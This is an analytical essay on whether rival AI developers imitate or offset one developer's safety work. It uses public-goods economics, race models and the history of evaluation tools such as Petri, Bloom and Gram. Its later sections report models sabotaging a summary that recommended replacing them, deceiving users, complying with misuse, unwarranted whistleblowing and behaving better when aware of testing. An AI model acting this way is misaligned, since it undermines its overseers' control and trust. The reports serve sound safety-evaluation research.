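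A generous act can also convey information. Brandt (2013) models a country that knows more than others do about the damage from pollution. If it makes a credible cut on its own, other countries infer that the damage is high and cut more themselves. For others to infer this, the cut has to be expensive enough that a country expecting little damage wouldn't have made it. Williams and Freund similarly suggested that a pause by Anthropic might have been a credible sign of danger.

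### Countries that cut first

The economist Michael Hoel applied the selfish version of the theory to climate change in 1991. *Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004) sets out his model and tests it. In the model, each country cuts emissions until the benefit to itself of cutting one more unit equals the cost, and that benefit falls as the total cut rises. If one country starts to act as if each unit were worth more to it than before, perhaps because its citizens care about the rest of the world, it cuts more and the other countries cut less. The total cut still rises, because the others cut less only when the total is higher.

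Sturm and Weimann's version has five countries. The willing country raises its cut from 30 units to 40, and the other four lower theirs from 47 to 46 each. The total rises from 218 to 224, so the other four offset 40% of the extra effort.

Hoel found that when countries go on to negotiate a treaty, one that has already made its cuts has a weaker bargaining position, and the total reduction after the talks is smaller than if it had waited. Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter saw the same danger in the American ban on most aerosols containing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The ban cut the American share of global emissions of these chemicals from about 50% to roughly 20%. They thought it had given other countries a free ride, at fairly modest cost to the United States, and might have seriously weakened American leverage. Any loss of leverage did not prevent governments from agreeing on a treaty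 in 1987.

Hoel's model leaves out the possibility that others might follow a good example, which Maltais hoped rich states could set. Sturm and Weimann tested this with 120 economics students, who played ten rounds in 24 groups of five, each student acting as a country. In half the groups, all five countries chose at the same time. In the rest, one country went first and the others saw its choice. Theory that assumes selfish players predicts that a visible leader will exploit its position by cutting less, so that total cuts fall.

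In 10 of the 12 groups with a leader, however, that student started at or near the level that would have been best for the whole group. In three of those groups, the followers did the same and kept it up until the second-last round. In the other seven, most followers didn't, and they took advantage of the leader and the few who had followed. Average total cuts were higher with a leader (297 and 282 units in the two versions of the game, against 247 and 251 without one), but with six groups in each version, the differences weren't statistically significant. The best possible totals were around 400.

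Groups whose leaders cut more also had followers who cut more. The influence could run in both directions, since a leader whose followers co-operate has good reason to continue, so this doesn't prove that leadership works. The leaders earned no more than a selfish leader would have. Sturm and Weimann conclude that countries shouldn't put much hope in setting a good example. But a success rate of three in twelve isn't negligible when the stakes are high, and there is little sign that a visible leader made things worse.

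### Carbon leakage

Emissions can also rise elsewhere through carbon leakage, which, unlike free-riding, can happen even if nobody abroad has considered the climate. If a carbon tax makes steel more expensive in one country, customers may buy it from another that has no tax. If the first country burns less coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more. A leakage rate of 14% means that for every 100 tonnes cut at home, emissions abroad rise by 14 tonnes. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, separate a country's response to other countries' cuts into free-riding, leakage and an income effect. The income effect can lower emissions abroad, because people who get richer from the extra trade may want stricter environmental policy.

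Current estimates of leakage are mostly well below 100%. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median rate is about 3%, but a few much higher cases, especially in basic metals and small open economies, raise the average to 14%. Carbon taxes and emissions trading increased both the volume of imports and the carbon emitted in making them. Support for clean technology tended to make imports cleaner.

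*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Models of these schemes predict an average leakage rate of 27%, with a range from −8% to 90%. Studies of actual outcomes find no significant effect on international trade, perhaps partly because the European Union gave vulnerable industries free permits in the early years. They do find that companies moved some investment to places without a scheme. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, however, companies also reduced emissions at sites the rules didn't cover.

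Leakage falls substantially when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions. In the models, bringing another 10% of global emissions into a scheme lowers the leakage rate by nearly five percentage points. One study in the review estimates that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts.

### Which safety goods invite displacement and which invite imitation

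Among AI developers, displacement is most likely where a rival is already funding the same work and the results are interchangeable. If a careful developer publishes a good test for a model's ability to help with biological weapons, a rival halfway through building its own may well stop. With best-shot goods, displacement is close to certain. But it may do no harm, because a second copy of the test would add little and the rival's team can move on to a danger that nobody is testing for. Displacement hurts the public when the rival cuts its total safety budget instead of moving the money to other safety work.

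Work that brings little credit is also easy to leave to others. A striking research result brings a company prestige and recruits, so it has reason to keep producing its own whatever its rivals publish. Maintaining a shared software tool for years brings little of either, and once one developer takes on the job, the others can forget about it. Hall's experiments suggest that rivals can also rely on a promise to make up for what they don't contribute, though less so if the promise depends on their contributing too.

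Rivals are more likely to imitate a contribution when they can see it, can compare it with their own and broadly accept that each of them owes something similar. They can see and compare a published safety report, but not a private grant to a researcher. It also helps if the pioneer makes the practice cheaper to copy, as support for clean technology seems to do, or if the contribution costs enough to show that the company believes its own warnings.

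For weakest-link goods, such as the security of each company's model weights, one developer's contributions displace almost none of another's, because securing one company's weights doesn't secure another's. Of the two effects, only imitation matters for these goods.

Gifts and restraint also affect rivals differently. A rival may stop writing tests because someone else has published them, but it gains no customers from the publication. It may well gain customers when another developer withholds a risky product or makes a model refuse more requests. That is much closer to carbon leakage, and it is the situation that models of AI races describe. If the climate evidence is a guide, the loss will be smallest where customers find it hard to switch and where most of the industry accepts the same limit.

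## How rival AI developers are predicted to respond

Game theorists have modeled how AI companies will react when a rival becomes more careful. A company can be more careful by slowing down, for instance by delaying a release or putting less computing power into research on new capabilities. It can also spend more on safeguards for its own products, or give safety knowledge away, for instance by publishing a test or a training method. Rivals may respond differently to each of these, although all of them are called "safety effort".

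### The first models

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known early model in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, any number of firms compete to be first to build an AI system that transforms society. Each firm has a given capability, which is how fast it could develop AI without precautions, and chooses how much of that speed to give up for safety. If the winner took too few precautions, there may be a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. Cutting safety makes a firm more likely to win, so each firm has a reason to cut, which pushes the others to do the same. The pressure should ease if one firm adds safety, but only because that firm is then less likely to beat the others.

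Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would help developers escape this trap. They named five conditions:

- The developers trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- They all lose a lot if nobody does.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that exploits the others' caution gains little.

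A company that slows down alone may lose its market. Publishing a safety test is usually much less risky, so companies should find it easier to start doing that without an agreement. Askell and her co-authors warn that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first. In some industries late entrants do better, and if that proves true of AI, a company would lose less by slowing down.

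In 2022 Robert Trager and four colleagues modelled what happens when safety gets cheaper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company about it, yet some years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. In the model, this happens through *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. Suppose a company's AI system carries a 4% risk of a serious accident and a new method would halve that. The company could keep the system's power unchanged and accept the lower risk, or it could build a more powerful system that brings the risk back towards 4%. Seat belts have a mild version of this problem, but drivers aren't competing for a prize. In the model, competition between companies can cancel the whole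 safety benefit.

The effect disappears if companies are already pushing performance as far as they can at reasonable cost. They can't turn extra safety into extra performance, so the improvement lowers the risk. A published safety method may therefore do the most good among reckless companies, while a small improvement may be wasted on moderately careful ones. Total risk can even rise, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires very restrictive assumptions.

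### When one developer slows down

The most encouraging recent prediction comes from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). The paper models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Being first is worth a great deal, but a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whoever caused it. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, and all the firms can end up better off.

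In this model, every unit a developer puts into safety is taken from speed, so we can't infer from the result how rivals would respond to a rich company that improved its safeguards without slowing down. The commitment also has to be credible, and a promise that lapses when a rival catches up is less credible.

As more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving general intelligence to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by another firm would hurt them anyway.

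Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the response numerically with three labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Gan sets the model up so that racing labs spend 50% on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the table, one lab restrains its capability research and the other two choose the shares that are best for themselves.

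| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopt the careful lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even if one lab almost stops, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the world gets about a quarter of the protection that a common rule would bring. Most of that protection comes from the careful lab itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk under Gan's formula would be about 61%, so their response accounts for only about four percentage points of the 18-point reduction in risk.

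A small amount of restraint by one lab could make rivals either slow down or speed up. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times as much. The 75% is also an input, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The labs in the model don't count revenue from customers, so they can nearly stop research for years more easily than a real company could. The table therefore gives better support for the claim that one lab achieves much less than a common rule than for any estimate of the difference.

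*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model in which two firms can outgrow a safety threshold, also considers what happens when each firm can watch the other and change speed at any time. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing can't last and they pace themselves. In between, either pattern can hold, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When the firms pace themselves, the leader gets some distance above the threshold and pauses, while the firm behind races until it catches up. A rival speeding up in response to a leader's pause therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the pause has failed, but the leader can't tell whether the rival will stop until it has caught up.

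Pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm that can build a lead in secret has more to gain from speeding up. This is a reason for developers to publish information about their own capabilities, though Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about everyone's position could make competing teams take more risks. Their result may differ because they modelled a single choice rather than a race in which firms can respond to each other.

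*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It models a race in which a shared catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins. A racer doesn't lower the risk by letting the other side win, so fear of catastrophe is no reason to hold back. The more hopeful models seem to differ in assuming that one racer's restraint lowers the total risk. The pessimistic model roughly fits a developer whose closest rival would reach the same capability a month later with the same safeguards.

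### Waiting for a rival to go first

A rival may also slow down for selfish reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it privately for a period first. Either product might be unsafe, and the two are likely to share flaws because they use similar technology. The first firm to release wins a larger market share, but its release also shows everyone whether its product is safe.

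If going first brings a large enough advantage, both firms may release too early. But if private tests are poor and the products are very alike, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from the result. Choi and colleagues call this free-riding "insufficient entry", because the firms would earn more together if both released at once. But when the possible harm to society is large, they find society does best if neither firm releases early, unless the later period counts for sufficiently more than the earlier one.

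A good safety test catches unsafe products before release, but it also gives a firm less reason to wait and see what happens to its rival. When a firm learns more from private testing than it would from a rival's release, that release makes it more eager to follow. In the model, more precise testing can make a premature race more or less likely, depending on the case, so a developer can't assume that publishing a better test will slow anyone down.

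### When a developer improves its own safeguards

Few models isolate how rivals respond when one developer improves its own safeguards without slowing down. Gan's model comes closest, but it raises safety's share of computing power at all three labs together, from 5% to 25%. The labs then increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving none for customers, because speed has become less dangerous for them. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited capability research. One developer's safeguards might also lead its rivals to race faster, though by less, because those safeguards lower a danger that everyone shares.

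Two other models concern suppliers and customers instead of rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and bargains over fees. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Tsoy assumes that the firms bear the cost of mistakes, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. Competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of its safety work. A provider that published its methods for free would capture even less, so profit alone gives it little reason to publish. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

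*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety requirement on one company can lead another to add less safety. A general-purpose developer builds a model, and a specialist company adapts and sells it. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 20 in revenue, the companies split the revenue equally, and adding *x* units costs the company that adds them *x*². Without regulation, each company adds 5 units, so the product has 10, and the developer earns 75 after subtracting 25 in costs from its 100 share of the revenue.

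Now suppose the government requires the specialist to sell products with at least 8 units. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 8, which costs it 64 out of its revenue of 80. The developer gets 80 at no cost, which is better than 75. The rule reduces safety from 10 units to 8 because the developer can rely on the specialist to supply it. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen requirements on both companies avoid this. Tsoy's model doesn't show the effect, and Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and its lack of competition between specialists.

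Cohen's worry about slack-taking could apply if a careful developer promised to bring an industry-wide safety programme up to a fixed level, because its rivals could then do less and leave the developer to make up the difference. A developer makes no such promise when it publishes finished work.

### When a developer gives safety knowledge away

The risk compensation that Trager and colleagues describe applies most directly to publishing safety research, and Gan's model gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose a discovery makes safety research 25% more productive at every lab. If the labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, they instead raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tested, this shift cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in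 risk. On those figures, publishing is still clearly worthwhile, but a developer that ignored its rivals' response would overestimate the benefit by a third or more.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety progress encourages restraint. Let *g* be the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let *m* be the rate at which both firms' profits grow if they race level with each other. Both do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if the yearly danger from racing is at least

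(1 − *g*) × *m*

If *m* is 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, pacing is worthwhile only once the danger reaches 5% a year. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, 2% is enough, because keeping pace with safety sacrifices less growth. This simple version assumes that the danger stays constant once firms pass the threshold. Pacing also requires each firm to resist the temptation to get ahead alone, and even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing.

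The two predictions may apply to different kinds of contribution. A single published method is like Trager's breakthrough, which a company can immediately trade for performance. A long programme of open research is more like a rise in *g*, because it gives companies reason to expect that safety will keep improving. But in the second model safety improves without any firm paying for it, so the model can't show whether a rival would cut its own research when a careful developer publishes more, the displacement economists find among donors.

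Published methods also save rivals money. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. If a free safety tool works like extra resources, publishing it is safer when there are few developers than when there are many. This is an extrapolation, since their model doesn't include published research.

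A developer might instead keep its safety methods secret, hoping to win the race and use its lead responsibly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives some indirect evidence against this. It examines which developer a government should help by making computing power cheaper. Helping one that cares much more about safety than its competitors often makes the race safer, but helping one that cares only somewhat more can often make the race more dangerous. A moderately careful developer therefore can't assume that its lead makes everyone safer.

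Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. This holds only if every lab takes part, and Gan notes that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The result gives a developer no reason to publish dangerous capability findings alone, and a lab that publishes only safety findings can still compete for the lead.

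### People who play the race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. It analysed the choices of 338 of the participants it recruited online, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, at 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe.

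The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players responded to their opponent's last move. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

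Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often, which gave the paper its title, but the evidence for this is weak. After two Safe moves, the effect was barely statistically significant in an analysis that included each player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in one that didn't (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

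The rules of the game may explain some of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for Unsafe at no risk. A struggling AI company would still face the consequences of a catastrophe it caused. Each player's choices in the experiment also endangered only that player, whereas the models above concern a shared danger. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people act less safely when competing than when alone.

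The finding about the opponent's last move is more useful to a careful developer, because it suggests that visible caution may lead a rival to be cautious too, as happens with conditional co-operation in other public-goods games. If falling behind does make companies reckless, slowing down also helps by putting the rival ahead. A developer near the front would also have a reason to share its safety methods with companies further back, since they would be the most tempted to skip safety work. The experiment didn't test this idea, because players couldn't share anything.

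Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

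Pham and colleagues also checked whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Results that depend this much on the model and the wording of the prompt are very weak evidence of how companies behave, and are a good reason not to substitute language models for people in this kind of study.

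### The missing data

These models start from assumptions about what firms want, the experiments use small payments or software, and none of them measures a real company's safety budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence about how well they work in the long term.

To measure how rivals respond, researchers would need each developer's yearly spending on safety, including staff and computing power, using shared definitions. The figures would have to separate safeguards for a company's own products from work that it gives away. Researchers would also need the dates when companies started, shrank or cancelled safety projects, to see what changed after a rival published something similar. Planned and actual testing times would show whether one company's delay led others to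 test for longer or to hurry. Since the whole industry may be changing at once, the best comparison would be between companies that were already working on the published problem and those that weren't.

Outside auditors could collect much of this. In September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to external audits of their safety controls. But as Gan points out, the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

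## What developers have released and funded, and who has used it

Without comparable figures for safety budgets, the best evidence of each developer's contribution is what it has published or funded and whether anyone else uses it. That evidence is fairly good for papers and tools but poor for funding.

### The record for 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carried more than fifty posts, most of them reporting research. Some came with materials that other researchers can use. In April 2025 Anthropic released the data behind a study of whether models accurately report their own reasoning. In March 2026 it released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, for testing methods of finding such behaviours. Anthropic also runs a fellowship in safety research, which began as a pilot in December 2024 and took applications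 for another round a year later.

The blog doesn't list costs, and its posts can't be added together like units of testing, because one tool that everybody uses may be worth more than thirty papers.

Google DeepMind recently ran two studies of whether its Gemini models would sabotage their own safeguards. One of them, *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), builds on a tool from Anthropic. Google (2026) also promises to keep sharing research and tools "with the broader ecosystem", but does not commit to any amount.

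In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats this as a model for deeper cooperation between competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI has also worked with METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes to check its models for major risks.

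Meta published a safety report for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Meta says its reports will cover where its tests fell short as well as what they found. One of the tests it ran was PropensityBench, which researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI built, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*.

xAI started from further back. In July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that it had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, although Elon Musk, who leads the company, had called AI an existential threat since 2014. (Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had also released models before the accompanying safety reports.) xAI has since published several reports. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives results on a dozen tests that other organisations had published and on three of its own. The borrowed ones include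 Anthropic's test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and an OpenAI test in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword.

The tests' makers published them so that companies would use them, and a developer that runs them and publishes the results is doing part of what the makers hoped for. Using the tests without paying therefore doesn't by itself make xAI a free rider. The complaint would have to be that xAI gives too little back, and its system card describes an internal audit tool but doesn't offer it to anyone else.

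Outside researchers have used Western tools to examine Chinese models. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) cites an independent safety evaluation that used one of Anthropic's tools to test Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot lets anyone download its models' weights, so researchers can run such tests without asking permission. But open weights also make it easier to remove a model's safeguards, so it is hard to say whether they count as a safety good overall.

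### Money

The developers' main joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, pays for independent research on reducing the risks of the most capable models. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members, when Felstead wrote, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers weren't members.

Companies could settle arguments about fair shares much more easily with a pooled fund than by comparing papers, because dollars can be added up. They could agree on a total, divide it in proportion to revenue and see who had paid. Support in kind is harder to value. METR, for instance, runs on donations, but developers give it access to their models and don't charge it for using them.

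Some of the safety work that developers neglect would cost very little to fund. Inspect Evals is an open collection of AI tests used by METR, RAND and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In *Inspect Evals*, a page on the charitable funding site Manifund, the team asked for $50,000 to keep operating while it looked for steadier income. Anthropic gave 400 times as much to Public First Action for political campaigning. Several donors supported the project, but the team still had to appeal for a sum that any large developer could easily have paid. This fits the earlier suspicion that companies neglect maintenance because it brings so little credit.

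### How Petri works

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is the best-documented case of one developer's safety work reaching its rivals. People on Anthropic's fellowship programme helped build it. It uses AI models to look for bad behaviour in another AI model, so researchers do not have to build each test situation by hand and read every conversation themselves.

A researcher starts by writing a *seed*, a short description of a situation to try. One of the built-in seeds concerns a user who is having a manic episode and wants encouragement. Three models then take over:

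- The *auditor* invents the details, writes the instructions that the tested model will see, and plays the user. It also makes up the results when the tested model tries to use a tool, such as an email account. If a line of conversation goes nowhere, it can go back and try another.
- The *target* is the model under test. It responds as it would to a real user.
- The *judge* reads the whole conversation and scores it for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, citing the messages that support each score.

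A conversation can run to 30 turns by default. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current guide to the tool, lists 38 qualities for the judge to score. Running a full set of more than 170 seeds takes a few hours.

At the launch, Anthropic tried 111 seeds on 14 models from several companies. Some models working for fictional companies tried to report their employers for wrongdoing, and a few did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. People still have to read the conversations, because a whistleblowing score alone would not show that the reported acts were harmless.

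Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because a model's score depends on the seeds used. If a model deceives users in half of the situations that tempt it to, and 10 seeds in 100 contain such a temptation, it deceives users in 5% of conversations. If 20 seeds do, the figure doubles to 10% although the model is the same. Two models can still be compared on the same seeds. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) checked this with pairs of models, one normal and one with its refusals removed. Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour separated the two almost perfectly when the auditor and judge were reliable models.

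Models often notice they are being tested and behave better. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible moves. Together, these changes produced a median 47% drop in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Anthropic could measure only awareness that the models put into words, so it would have missed any suspicions they didn't state.

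### How Bloom differs

In December 2025 Anthropic released a second tool, Bloom, which measures how often a model shows a particular behavior. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) suggests using Petri to discover a problem and then the new tool to measure how common it is.

A Bloom user describes a behaviour, such as a model favouring itself when asked to choose between products. Bloom works out what would count as an example, writes many different scenarios, runs them and has a judge score each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

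To validate these rates, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten oddities. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from reading the conversations that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

Bloom's release came with results for 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces Bloom, an open-source tool for researchers evaluating AI behavior* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1 ran these evaluations. It had agreed with human scorers more closely than the ten other judges Gupta and colleagues tried, but they admit this was probably partly because they had refined their prompts by correcting Claude's mistakes. That is a sensible way to build a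 tool quickly, but it gives a competitor whose model does badly a reason to object to the results.

### Why Anthropic handed Petri over

Petri faced the same difficulty from its launch. In Anthropic's initial results, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the results very provisional and warned that the comparison was complicated by Sonnet's frequent comments that it might be in a test. Even so, a company has good reason to be wary of a test that a competitor designed and scored, and on which the competitor's own model did best.

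For the January 2026 version, Anthropic used both a Claude and a GPT model as auditors, and three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every conversation. This time Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well, while Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users about things it had done without being asked.

In May 2026 Anthropic passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that makes tools for evaluating AI (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 8 May 2026). Anthropic said it wanted Petri to be independent of any AI company so that people across the industry would see its results "as neutral and credible". The handover came with a third version of Petri, which lets users change the auditor and the target separately and has Bloom built in.

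The transfer gives competitors real assurance, because Anthropic can no longer quietly change the test to suit its next model. Meridian now develops Petri with a team from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). But changing the owner doesn't make the existing contents neutral, since Anthropic's researchers wrote the original seeds and chose what the judge should look for. Meridian's sample commands still use Claude models as auditor and judge to test a model from OpenAI. Users can substitute any models, though many will presumably copy the example.

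One company released Petri, but the tool also depends on public money because it runs on Inspect, a testing framework that the UK government's AISI develops. According to UK AISI, Inspect's creator, J. J. Allaire, wrote that he wanted to give governments, researchers and companies a common technical foundation, and that hundreds of users had contributed to the framework.

### What rivals did with it

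At least two of Anthropic's competitors have built on Petri, and the dates suggest that neither waited for it to have a neutral owner. xAI described its version on 7 April 2026, a month before the handover. Google DeepMind published Gram on 28 May, three weeks after the handover, so the work must have started before then.

xAI made an internal tool from Petri 2.0 and wrote its own scenarios. In some of them, Grok discovers that the people it works for are doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village, and xAI checks whether Grok acts against them without being told to. Grok 4.20 acted against users in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4. The audit also turned up bad news. When the instructions from the business deploying the model encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it 32% of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. xAI published both results.

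Google DeepMind changed more. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains that Petri had three drawbacks for studying sabotage:

- It mixed very different kinds of misbehaviour, which made the results hard to interpret. Gram uses 17 scenarios that are all about sabotage by AI agents doing coding or research.
- Its auditor pushed the target towards misbehaving, sometimes by putting misaligned reasoning into the target's mouth. Gram has a setting in which the auditor only simulates the surroundings and watches.
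- It didn't show why a model misbehaved. Gram adds an AI investigator that recreates the incident and changes one thing at a time.

Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of Gram's simulations, and in up to 8% when the auditor pushed them. In one case, Gemini was summarising a budget that recommended replacing it. The investigator found that deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Google DeepMind also used its real internal code to build separate tests that give a model a chance to weaken the systems that monitor it. No Gemini model did so unless researchers added prompts that encouraged it.

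Adopting Petri clearly added to Google DeepMind's own work. The company already had a programme on scheming, and it used Petri as a starting point, published its improvements and continued with tests of a different kind. It is less clear whether adoption added to xAI's work. xAI's model card reports the new audit alongside refusal tests reused from an earlier model, so the company hasn't dropped its older tests. But outsiders don't know whether xAI would otherwise have built its own audit tool or, if so, what it did with the money it saved.

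Evidence about the other developers is weaker. OpenAI's models have served as targets, auditors and judges in Petri, but that doesn't mean OpenAI uses it. The most committed user outside the industry seems to be AISI, which tried Petri before its release and has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

Rivals have therefore shared the software much more than the measurements. xAI and Google DeepMind each wrote their own scenarios, so Grok's 14% and Gemini's 2–3% can't be compared. A company can borrow code from a competitor it distrusts, because it can read the code and change it. Accepting a competitor's ranking takes more trust. The handover will make a difference only if it gets several developers to run the same seeds with the same judges and publish the results.

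### Objections to giving safety work away

Critics can object that a careful developer is helping its competitors sell more. A company that uses Petri to make its chatbot less deceptive gets a better product, and Anthropic has paid for part of the improvement. This is mostly a success for a safety good, since the public wants every chatbot to be less deceptive. It becomes a problem if the rival uses the gain to develop AI faster, as happens in some of the race models.

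*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies can share much of their safety research while giving up very little competitive advantage. The document came out of an April 2025 conference with more than a hundred participants from 11 countries. Contributors came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, though in a personal capacity. It calls such research an "area of mutual interest" and compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. Its examples include risk thresholds, ways of evaluating risks and certain methods of verification. Developers have a selfish reason to share these, because a disaster or a criminal's successful misuse of AI would hurt everyone.

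That is persuasive for tests and standards. It is less persuasive for research that makes models work better, and the two kinds of work aren't always easy to tell apart. In April 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that had outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic took this to suggest that automating such research was already practical. The finding could speed up safety work at every company, but it also encourages the automation of AI research that Amodei wants to slow down. A developer that owes the public more safety work could reasonably give publishing tests priority over publishing results like this one.

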